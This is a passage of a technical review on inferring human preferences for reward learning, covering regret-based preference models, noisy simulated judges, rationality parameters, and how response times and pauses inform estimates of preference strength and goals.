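The disagreement disappears if both clips start in the same place, the outcome of each action is certain, and the clips run until the task is over. If the two corridor clips continue to the door, they last six and nine seconds, and the faster walk has a 95% chance of being preferred under both models. But long clips take longer to watch, and a judge who sees a whole task gives only one answer about all of it.

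Because of chance, a bad decision can turn out well and a good one badly. Buying a winning lottery ticket scores well on summed reward, but under regret it still counts as a mistake if the ticket was a bad bet. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes regret from a third score, the change in expected return, which adds the gain or loss in state value to the summed reward and so includes luck.

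The distinction matters for interruptions. Suppose the walker stayed at position 5 for three seconds because of a phone call rather than by choice. No available action would have been better, so the regret is zero, and someone who judges decisions should be indifferent between the clips. But someone who judges results would still prefer the nonstop walk 95% of the time, ignoring the small chance of further calls, because the interrupted walker ends up three steps behind.

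A judge can make this distinction only if the clip shows the phone. Otherwise the judge has to guess why the walker stopped, just as a program that learns from demonstrations does. If the walker stopped to check a note and the judge doesn't know that, the judge's answer teaches the program to penalize careful behavior.

### Which score fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Most roads cost one dollar per move and brick roads cost two. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Participants recruited online learned these amounts, practiced driving, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

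Regret predicted the judges' answers better than summed reward did, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing 50–50 every time would score 0.69, so neither model predicted individual answers well. A more direct test held the difference in summed reward constant, and the judges still tended to favor clips that improved the van's prospects, with correlations of at least 0.3.

The regret model also needed fewer training answers. With about 18 to 90, it produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With 180 or more, both models always did. Before these tests, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its reward function led to worse driving than random moves.

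This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, though the instructions told participants what everything was worth, which real judges are not told. It is only indirect evidence about pauses, because the van had no action for waiting and stood still only when it drove into a house or the edge of the map.

### An advantage function mistaken for a reward function

Most programs assume that people judge clips by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these programs learn if people judge by regret instead. The paper puts both models in a common form, in which a clip's score is the sum of some number $g(s,a)$ over its steps. The program finds the $g$ that best explains people's answers and treats it as a reward function. If people judged by regret, this $g$ is the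 optimal advantage function $A^*$.

In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for every second before the walker reaches the door, whatever the walker does. The advantage of stepping forward is 0, that of waiting is −1, and that of stepping back is −2, since the walker has to make up the lost step. A program that assumes that preferences reflect summed reward would treat these advantages as rewards. It would infer that the walker dislikes standing still and dislikes walking backward twice as much, when the walker only wants to arrive soon.

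The mistake can be harmless as long as the corridor stays the same. The best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero, so the highest achievable total from any state is also zero, and a machine reaches it by always taking the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the true reward. Learning can even be faster, because the machine can identify the best action without waiting for a distant payoff.

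Comparisons of equally long clips determine $g$ only up to an additive constant. Adding $c$ to every second adds $5c$ to both five-second clips, so the predictions don't change. Stepping forward is then worth $c$ and waiting $c - 1$. With $c = 0.5$, waiting still loses half a point a second, and the machine walks to the door. With $c = 1.5$, the machine gains half a point for every second of waiting, so it can collect points forever by standing in the corridor.

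The same ambiguity arises even if people do judge by summed reward. If every clip ends before the walker reaches the door, a reward of +1 per second fits people's answers as well as −1 does, but +1 makes reaching the door the worst thing the walker could do.

A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task and set the reward there to zero. A clip with two steps from position 8 and three seconds beyond the door then totals −2, which a judge can compare with −5 for a walker who never arrives. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the highest value of $g$ in each state closer to zero, but it didn't reach zero.

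Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to see when the remaining error matters. They compared using the learned numbers as rewards to plan with and simply taking the action with the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the machine could gain points by going around in a loop. Using the wrong interpretation therefore usually does little harm, but Knox and colleagues warn that it often gives a machine an arbitrary bias toward finishing a task or never finishing it.

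The mistake is clearer when the environment changes. Suppose someone opens a second door at position 0 that serves the walker equally well. From position 2, the best route under the true reward function is two steps back. The advantage function learned in the old corridor still gives each of those steps −2 and each step forward 0, so a machine that uses it as a reward walks eight steps to the old door.

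Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to the fine-tuning of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The standard method scores each reply as if the conversation ended there, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply can affect later turns. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those later effects.

### Learning a policy without a reward

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) accepts that judges use regret and skips the reward function. It relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its behavior random. The best policy in that setting satisfies

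$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

so the program can replace each advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a policy's probability. (The method also discounts later steps, which the corridor example leaves out.) It then adjusts the policy directly until the clips people preferred are more probable under it than the clips they rejected. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no trial and error.

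One of the two corridor clips contains three steps where the other contains three waits. If the policy steps forward with probability $p$ everywhere, the clips' scores differ by $3\alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If judges prefer the nonstop clip 95% of the time, this difference is about 3, so the program learns to step forward 73% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 90% of the time with $\alpha = 0.46$.

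*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on this method, repeats the two criticisms that motivated it: summed reward describes human preferences poorly, and the reinforcement learning that normally follows is computationally hard. Learning without a reward avoids mistaking an advantage for a reward, but it leaves nothing from which to work out a new plan when the situation changes, such as when a second door opens.

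### Training judges to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer rather than change the formula to suit them. They used the same kind of delivery game and kept the true rewards fixed. Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, others learned to calculate one of them, and others only got a differently worded question. Comparison groups did the ordinary task.

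| Change | People per group | Aim: summed reward | Aim: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 39 to 43 | Answers fit better; learned reward improved | Answers fit better; learned reward improved |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Answers fit better; learned reward did poorly | Answers fit better; learned reward improved |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Answers fit better; learned reward improved | No shift in answers; learned reward improved |
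| New wording of the question | 9 | Small shift; learned reward improved | No significant shift; learned reward improved |

Showing people the number demonstrates that they can follow either model, but it has no practical use because it requires knowing the true reward. Training is more realistic. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, probably because of fatigue, since participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. There was also less to gain, since untrained people's answers already fit regret better than trained people's answers fit summed reward. Training people to add up rewards could backfire. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor reward learned in the same game to ambiguities in the summed-reward model, which would remain even if judges followed the model perfectly.

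The new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by the change in expected return, but it moved their answers significantly toward regret. These experiments show that wording can affect answers, but with nine or ten people per group they are too small to establish which wording to use.

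### Judges who slip, skip or remember only the end

Even a judge with the right score in mind can press the wrong button. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated judges with such flaws. Their general formula replaces a clip's summed reward with a weighted sum,

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip. With $\gamma = 1$ every moment counts equally, and a smaller $\gamma$ favors the end. The benchmark includes a perfect judge and five others, each with one change:

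- a noisy judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$;
- a mistaken judge reverses 10% of answers;
- a skipping judge refuses to compare two clips when neither shows much of the desired behavior;
- an "equal" judge declares a tie when the sums are close;
- a short-sighted judge uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so that in a 50-step clip the first step counts less than a hundredth as much as the last.

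A judge who gives more weight to the end of a clip also scores identical pauses differently depending on when they occur. Suppose the judge subtracts one point for each second of waiting, before weighting. In a five-second clip, a three-second wait lowers the score by 2.20 points if it comes at the start and 2.71 if it comes at the end. The judge prefers the clip with the early pause 63% of the time, and a program that assumes equal weights would infer that waiting is worse in some places than in others.

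Reversed answers make a pause seem to matter less than it does. For the two corridor clips, a 10% error rate lowers the share preferring the nonstop walk from 95% to 86%. A program that doesn't allow for errors would estimate the penalty for a wasted second at 0.61 points instead of 1. If a longer clip contained ten seconds of waiting, the estimate would be 0.22, because the share can't exceed 90% however long the wait.

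Lee and colleagues tested two learning programs on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers, whether from the noisy judge or the mistaken one, often made the programs perform much worse. Skipping comparisons and declaring ties did much less harm, and on a hard four-legged walking task they led to better results than perfect answers. One plausible reason is that a perfect judge always picks the slightly better clip, and a program designed to allow for errors in close calls infers from this consistency that the clips differ greatly.

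*RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, uses the same kinds of simulated judges. They are convenient for comparing methods, but they all judge by the sum of the true rewards. A program could handle every judging error simulated in the benchmark and still infer the wrong values from people who judge by regret. The simulated judges also answer instantly, so they leave out the hesitation that can show a real judge found the choice close.

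More recent evidence suggests that some errors are not random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instill a norm. Collecting more answers from the same people would not average out this shift, and a 10% error rate would not describe it.

### Separate rationality levels for doing and judging

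Many projects combine demonstrations with comparisons and use the same $\beta$ for both, although steering a robot is often much harder than judging a clip. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fit $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). They first ask a person to pursue a known reward function, then choose the $\beta$ that makes the person's behavior most probable. Because they know the reward, they can tell a careless walker from one who is in no hurry. This assumes that the person is equally careful in the real task.

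Overestimating $\beta$ is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a judge loses a point for every wasted second but mistakenly picks the corridor clip with the pause. The program compares two hypotheses, that the judge minds waiting and that the judge is indifferent to it.

| $\beta$ the program assumes | Probability of this answer if the judge minds waiting | Evidence for indifference |
|---|---|---|
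| 0.1 | 43% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.01% | About 4,000 to 1 |

When the assumed $\beta$ is high, one mistake can outweigh a long record of correct answers. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed $\beta$ is, but a $\beta$ that is too low makes the inference less certain than it could be.

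In simulated grid worlds, a fitted $\beta$ worked almost as well as the true one and much better than the default $\beta = 1$ when people acted very erratically. It also helped with two systematic biases, short-sightedness and excessive attention to the best moment, though it often still did much worse than a program that knew the exact bias. It did not help with optimism or pessimism, and no single $\beta$ fit people with those biases across different rewards.

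The simulations also showed that demonstrations reveal more about the reward when people are highly rational, while comparisons reveal more when people are erratic, even if they are equally erratic in both. A highly rational person's demonstration is informative because it is a choice among all possible paths. A person acting almost at random will usually produce a demonstration that reveals little, but a program can pick two clips whose comparison is informative whichever one the person prefers. A program with the wrong $\beta$ can therefore request the less informative kind of evidence as well as misinterpret what it gets.

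Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the program could choose which kind of evidence to request. The researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study confirms that a program should adjust to a difference in difficulty, but it doesn't show that judging is always easier than demonstrating. It is also unclear how to get someone to adopt a known reward function for the calibration outside an experiment.

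### Asking about what demonstrations left unclear

A person can also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature $i$ of a task its own rationality level:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in demonstration $\tau$, such as the distance between a robot's coffee cup and a laptop, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature. As with $\beta$ and $c$ in the corridor, only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ matters. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether someone ignored the laptop because they didn't care about it or because keeping the cup upright took all their attention.

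The program looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations, both when the simulated demonstrators pursue that feature and when they ignore it. It also uses a language model to exclude features irrelevant to the task. It then names the unclear feature and requests new demonstrations that take it into account.

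This would detect some pauses but not others. If nine corridor walks take ten seconds and one takes eighteen because of a phone call, the variance in duration is 6.4 instead of zero, which could prompt a useful question about whether time matters. If the walker stops for eight seconds on every walk, out of habit or because of poor controls, the variance is zero and the program would not ask.

Twelve people tested the approach by guiding a robot arm that carried a mug. When the robot named the unclear feature, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behavior by 0.021 on a scale where 1 spans the whole range of available movements. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behavior. But the gain depended on giving more weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. Without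 that weighting, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature seems to help mainly by telling the program what the person was attending to. Participants did not find it less work or clearly prefer it.

Asking for more demonstrations also puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. Its program keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then selects the pair of clips whose comparison should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. An ordinary program would start from everything the demonstrations seemed to show and use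 its first questions to correct false conclusions about the unclear features.

In simulations with a robot arm carrying a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil, the quality of the learned behavior was on average 13.0% higher than with the ordinary approach after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the kitchen settings. Most of the improvement came from dropping misleading estimates. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-demonstrated feature as unclear, the program discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

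A study with twelve people tested the effects of starting from the corrected estimates and of telling judges which feature to focus on. After ten comparisons, each change had significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Telling judges which feature to focus on also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload they reported. These results support targeted questions more strongly than the demonstration study does, but the researchers supplied the correct list of unclear features in every condition, so the study did not test how well those features can be identified.

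Telling judges which feature to look at is another way of making people fit a model, because the program then assumes that they ignore everything else. The simulated judges did ignore everything else, and the explanations sped up learning at first. With one unclear feature, however, the results then declined, because answers about a single feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others. Some human judges noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

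## What response times reveal about preferences

Suppose two judges compare the same pair of corridor clips and both prefer the one without the pause. One answers immediately, and the other takes ten seconds. A program that receives only the answers treats the judges alike, although the slower one probably found the clips closer in quality. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments on food, money and risk in which people decided faster when they had a stronger preference. So a judge's hesitation is evidence of how strong a preference is, and it is easy to record. But a judge who stops to answer the phone also takes longer, and the two delays look identical in the data.

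### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift diffusion model is the standard account of how preference, choice and time fit together. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options and decides once the total is large enough. In the version that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, the total after $\tau$ units of time is

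$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$$

The drift $v$ is the difference in value between the options. $B(\tau)$ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance that grows by one per unit of time. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches $+a$ and the second if it reaches $-a$. The barrier $a$ measures caution. People with a higher barrier answer more slowly and more consistently.

At the moment of decision, the total equals $a$ times the choice $c$, coded as +1 or −1. The noise contributes nothing on average, so $a\,\mathbb{E}[c] = v\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $T$ is the decision time. The averages are

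$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

(If $v = 0$, the average time is $a^2$.) Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which $a$ and $v$ appear only as a product. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a judge is cautious with a mild preference or less cautious with a strong one, just as we could not tell from the corridor log whether a walker was careless or unhurried. We can tell from response times, because a judge with $a = 2$ and $v = 1$ and a judge with $a = 1$ and $v = 2$ both pick the better option in 98% of choices, but the first takes four times as long on average.

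Response times also help distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones. With $a = 1$, raising $v$ from 2 to 3 increases the share of choices that favor the better option only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but shortens the average decision by almost a third.

### What an interruption does to the estimate

Let $a = 1$ and $v = 2$. The average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, so their ratio is 2, the correct value. Suppose one answer in ten arrives 5 units late because the judge took a phone call. If a unit is two seconds, a typical decision takes about one second and the call adds ten. The choices stay the same, but the average time rises to 0.98 and the estimate falls from 2 to 0.98.

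With a weaker preference, $v = 0.5$, the average time rises from 0.92 to 1.42 and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The estimate falls by about a third for the weak preference and by half for the strong one, because the added half-unit is a larger share of the total time when decisions are quick. The estimate cannot exceed 2, since the average choice is at most 1 and the average time is now at least 0.5.

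Interruptions that are equally common on every question shrink the apparent differences between preferences but keep their order. Interruptions concentrated on a few questions can also change the order. If the phone rang only during the question with $v = 2$, that preference would appear slightly weaker than an undisturbed preference of strength 1.

Psychologists usually deal with such delays by discarding extreme times. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) gives the standard limits as 0.1 or 0.2 seconds at the low end and 2.5 or 3 seconds at the high end. In the example, dropping every time above 3 units removes all the late answers and restores the strong estimate to 2. The weak estimate comes out slightly too high, at 0.54, because the cutoff also removes some genuinely slow decisions. But the cutoff would miss a distraction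 of only 1 unit, which would lower the strong estimate to 1.66. The standard limits also suit quick laboratory tasks, whereas carefully comparing two long texts can easily take a minute.

The judge's attention can also wander while they are still looking at the screen, which slows the build-up of evidence for part of the decision. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that replacing a changing drift (the rate at which evidence builds up) with its average over the decision can give wrong estimates, however much data there is.

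### How people read each other's delays

People often make inferences from hesitation. In an example from Gates and colleagues, a friend immediately picks a movie over a hike but takes much longer to pick a movie over a museum. She probably likes museums more than hiking, though she chose neither.

In their first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two covered bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (no preference) to 50 (strong preference). Ratings fell by 2.87 points with each additional second, from about 36 for the fastest choice to about 19 for the slowest. About one viewer in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

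A second experiment, with 478 people, resembled the movie example. The person in the videos chose item A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds. On average, viewers thought there was a 58% chance that the person would choose C over B. When the choices alone implied the answer, the average was between 72% and 75%. So viewers used the times, but trusted them less than the choices.

A quick answer can also come from carelessness. A judge with a low barrier of $a = 0.7$ and no preference takes 0.49 units on average, about as long as the judge with $a = 1$ and $v = 2$. In further experiments, Gates and colleagues described the person in the video as cautious or careless, and viewers took the description into account.

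The videos showed the person looking back and forth between the bowls, which gave viewers good reason to attribute the delay to deliberation. A program that receives only the response time lacks this evidence. The choices were staged, so the experiments show how people interpret delays but not how often those interpretations are right.

### Learning from choices and times together

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone reveal little about how much a customer dislikes each product, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. Their program divides the average choice on each question by the average time, then uses linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options.

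Response times help more when the preference is stronger. With $a = 1$, a program that uses only choices needs about seven times as many answers to estimate $v = 2$ as precisely as one that also uses response times. For $v = 0.5$, it needs only about 18% more.

To test the method, the researchers took three data sets of human choices and response times, fitted the drift diffusion model to each participant, and simulated answers to new questions. The program had a fixed amount of each simulated participant's time to find their favorite option. In all three data sets, it succeeded more often when it used response times as well as choices. A program that used only choices and concentrated on close calls did worse than one that spread its questions more evenly, partly because close calls take longer to answer.

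People also need time to read a question before they start to weigh the options. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving this reading time in the data made almost no difference. But they treated it as constant for each person, and a constant delay is easier to handle than an occasional long interruption, which their simulations did not include. They acknowledge that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

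Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) tested a related method on real answers in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitting it to people's choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. After training on 100 choices per person, it predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, better than a model trained on choices alone. It also estimated people to be more patient than that model did, so including response times changed the inferred values as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

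Large training sets often ask each question only once, which leaves nothing to average. A program can instead learn to predict the average time for each question, but a poor prediction then distorts the estimated preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem with what they call an orthogonal loss. With $a = 1$, the program looks for the reward difference $r(X)$ that minimizes the average of

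$$\bigl(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\bigr)^2$$

Here $X$ is the pair of options, $Y$ is the answer (+1 or −1), $T$ is the recorded time, $t(X)$ is the predicted average time, and $\tilde r(X)$ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference. Suppose the true difference is 2, but the predicted average time is 0.98 when it should be 0.48. Dividing the average choice by this prediction would give 0.98 instead of 2. The formula's middle term corrects for the gap between the predicted and recorded times. If the first estimate is 2, the corrected result is exactly 2, and even a first estimate of 1.5 gives 1.75.

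The correction works only if the recorded times are accurate. When phone calls lengthen them, the program learns to predict a time of 0.98, which leaves no gap to correct, and its estimate of the preference is again 0.98. A variant that calculates the expected time from the first estimate does even worse. The calculated time is 0.48 and the recorded time is 0.98, so the variant overcorrects the estimate to −0.07, as though the judge slightly preferred the option they almost always reject. Sawarni and colleagues also propose capping each recorded time, mainly because their proofs require bounded values. With the learned prediction, a cap of 2 units would raise the estimate from 0.98 to about 1.5.

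The experiments used only simulated response times, so none of the delays came from real interruptions such as a phone call. In one series of tests, random neural networks generated the simulated judges' true rewards. With the most cautious judges, the squared error fell from 20.2 with choices alone to 10.1 with the orthogonal loss. The reward lost through wrong decisions fell by only 18%, because many decisions depend on which option is better, not on how much better it is.

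### Limiting the influence of long delays

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times. Their program sorts each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and learns to assign larger differences in value to the faster ones. If $s_j$ is the difference in value between the chosen and the rejected option in the $j$-th fastest of $k$ answers, the probability of the observed order is

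$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary tie that always comes last. With only one answer in the list, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

If a phone call delays an answer, that answer can fall to the bottom of the annotator's list, but a half-hour call lowers it no further than a one-minute call. The answer still ranks above the imaginary tie, so it counts as a preference for the chosen option, though the weakest on the list. Sorting each annotator's answers separately also keeps a habitually slow person from appearing indifferent to everything.

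With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the accuracy of a program that used only choices. It did not benefit from real times in MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowd workers compared pairs of texts. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the signal was obscured because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and justify their answers. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was a better guide to preference strength, and raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. The result with real times deserves more weight than the simulations, because those times came from the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models.

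Such data sets usually pool answers from many anonymous people, which causes another problem. Suppose a third of them strongly prefer reply A ($v = 2$) and the rest mildly prefer reply B ($v = -0.6$). The average preference is 0.27 in favor of A, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices slightly favors B. Dividing the average choice by the average time also wrongly favors B.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by multiplying each answer by a weight that depends on how long the answer took. They prove that the average of the weighted answers equals the average preference if everyone has the same barrier. With $a = 1$, the weight is 4.0 for an answer after 0.2 units, 1.08 after 0.48 units, 0.16 after 1 unit and almost zero after 5.

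Echenique and colleagues designed the weights for mixed populations, but the weights also make the method resistant to interruptions. If one answer in ten arrives 5 units late, those answers almost disappear from the sum, and every estimate falls by a tenth. But very fast answers get large weights. A click after 0.05 units has a weight of 19, so an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand reply without reading could seriously distort the result.

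The table compares the estimates when $a = 1$ and one answer in ten arrives 5 units late.

| Method | True preference 2 | True preference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice divided by average time | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| The same, without times above 3 units | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| Sawarni and colleagues, with the average time learned from the records | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Sawarni and colleagues, with the average time calculated from a correct first estimate | −0.07 | 0.23 |
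| Echenique and colleagues, with the correct barrier | 1.80 | 0.45 |

The simple cutoff does so well because the delays are long. If they lasted only 1 unit, the weights would still give 1.80 for the strong preference, while the cutoff would give 1.66.

On real choices between sooner and later rewards, the weighted method brought only a small gain. Echenique and colleagues measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the direction of the average of 98 individual estimates, with 1 as a perfect match. Their method reached 0.998, while the choice-only method leveled off at about 0.993. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that, in theory, response times also let a reward model for mixed groups adapt to new kinds of annotator, which choices alone do not allow in general.

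### Pauses between moves

In a longer task, a pause may show which goal a person is planning for. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Suppose a box is one push away from square A, while reaching square B means pushing the box away and then back. A player who stops to think at this point is more likely to be aiming for B. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, built a program that makes this inference. For each possible goal $g$, it considers the probability of the actions $a_j$ and thinking times $t_j$ in the situations $s_j$:

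$$P(O \mid g) = \prod_j P(a_j \mid g, s_j)\, \prod_j P(t_j \mid g, s_j), \qquad P(t_j \mid g, s_j) \propto e^{-|t^*(s_j, g) - t_j|}$$

The expected time $t^*$ comes from a simulated player who searches through possible moves and tends to stop sooner when the best move is clearly better than the second-best.

The researchers asked 50 people to solve 24 puzzles, each with four possible goals. Each puzzle allowed only one first move, so that move revealed nothing about the goal. Without timing, the program therefore ranked the true goal 2.5 out of 4 on average, the same as guessing. When it also used the time before the first move, the average rank improved to 1.75. This is good evidence that planning time carries information about goals. But the test had only 24 cases, one for each puzzle, which suggests that the researchers pooled the times of all 50 players. Pooling would hide any one player's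 distractions, so the result is weaker evidence that a program can infer a goal from a single pause.

They also tested the program on ten kinds of simulated planning problems, using the first quarter of each sequence of actions. Random guessing scores 10, and lower scores are better.

| Use of timing | Accurate timing model | Cruder timing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Added to the evidence from actions | 3.82 | 7.10 |
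| Only to break ties between goals | 4.43 | 6.16 |

When timing evidence could override the evidence from actions, a poor timing model gave worse results than no timing model. Using the model only to break ties gave up some of the possible gain but avoided the overall loss. The accurate model had an unfair advantage because it had also generated the times, yet in one domain it still worsened the average rank of the true goal from 1.99 to 3.16.

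Timing improves goal inference most when few actions have been observed. In a block-stacking domain, it improved the true goal's average rank from 2.53 to 1.67 after a quarter of the actions, but only from 1.03 to 1.00 after all of them. Timing is therefore most useful to a machine that has to help early, but if that machine misreads a pause, it has fewer actions with which to correct the mistake.

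A later study, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024), measured average thinking times of 2.84 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was hard. If a program puts these two numbers directly into the timing formula, any pause of 7.75 seconds or more favors the hard goal by about 136 to 1, even if the player was on the phone. A pause may also come from a delicate movement, as it often does in robot tasks, or from planning several moves at once before carrying them out without stopping.

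People are more cautious than the program about inferring goals from such pauses. In the 2023 study, observers guessed the easy goal less often after a three-second pause than after a half-second one, but they still leaned toward it after three seconds, when the program favored the hard goal. The later study, with 95 people, found that observers relied mainly on actions and secondarily on timing. Such caution makes sense when an observer cannot see why the player stopped.

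### Time spent reading and viewing

Online services often record how long a page stays open or a video plays, without asking the user to choose between two options. A long duration is then even harder to interpret. In a comparison, a slow answer suggests a weak preference, but someone who has an article open for ten minutes may be fascinated, confused or away from the screen.

Small studies of reading and computer use support the first two explanations. In *Designing for Understanding* (2026), people who spent longer looking at a privacy policy remembered more of it (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests they were paying attention. But people whose gaze rested longer on single points remembered slightly less (−0.10), which suggests they were having difficulty. *The Frustrometer* (2026) followed 12 people through tasks with data charts. When they spent more of a task stuck, they reported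 more frustration and less confidence.

The time people spend on a page can depend on its design as well as their interest in the content. In a randomized experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) found a median reading time of 10 seconds for one presentation of a policy and 55 seconds for another, though random assignment should have made the groups about equally interested in privacy. One version of the experiment logged the time spent on the policy and a slide summary as a single duration, so its 70-second median can't be divided between the two. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) reports that people took about 83 seconds longer to answer questions with an interactive graphic than with plain text. A program that treated these times as a measure of interest would learn to recommend pages that take longer to use.

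It is harder to detect when a participant is absent, and total time is a poor guide. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 online sessions had a median length of about 14 minutes, and the longest took over an hour. The longest session could reflect careful thought or time away from the task. Very short times are ambiguous too, since almost half of the fastest 5% of participants still wrote comments.

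Researchers can also ask readers about their attention. *Is Log-Traced Engagement Enough?* (2026) combines the reading logs of students at Kyushu University with a questionnaire about how prone they are to mind wandering and to becoming absorbed in what they do. The answers describe general tendencies, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a student was still at the desk during a particular ten-minute gap in the log.

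## What pauses and detours do to time-to-goal labels

Time-to-goal labels score each moment of a finished task by when it occurs, on the assumption that later moments are closer to the goal. Robotics researchers want such scores because feedback given only at the end of a task doesn't show which of the robot's movements helped, and scoring every moment by hand is rarely practical. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) find a group of methods that assume progress increases with time, although a robot can also stall or undo its earlier work.

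### Two labels from one clock

For step $t$ of a successful recording that lasts $T$ steps, the two labels are

$$\text{elapsed share} = \frac{t}{T}, \qquad \text{steps remaining} = -(T-t)$$

The steps-remaining label is the return from step $t$ onward if every step before success earns a reward of −1. In a ten-step corridor walk, position 5 has an elapsed share of 0.5 and a steps-remaining label of −5.

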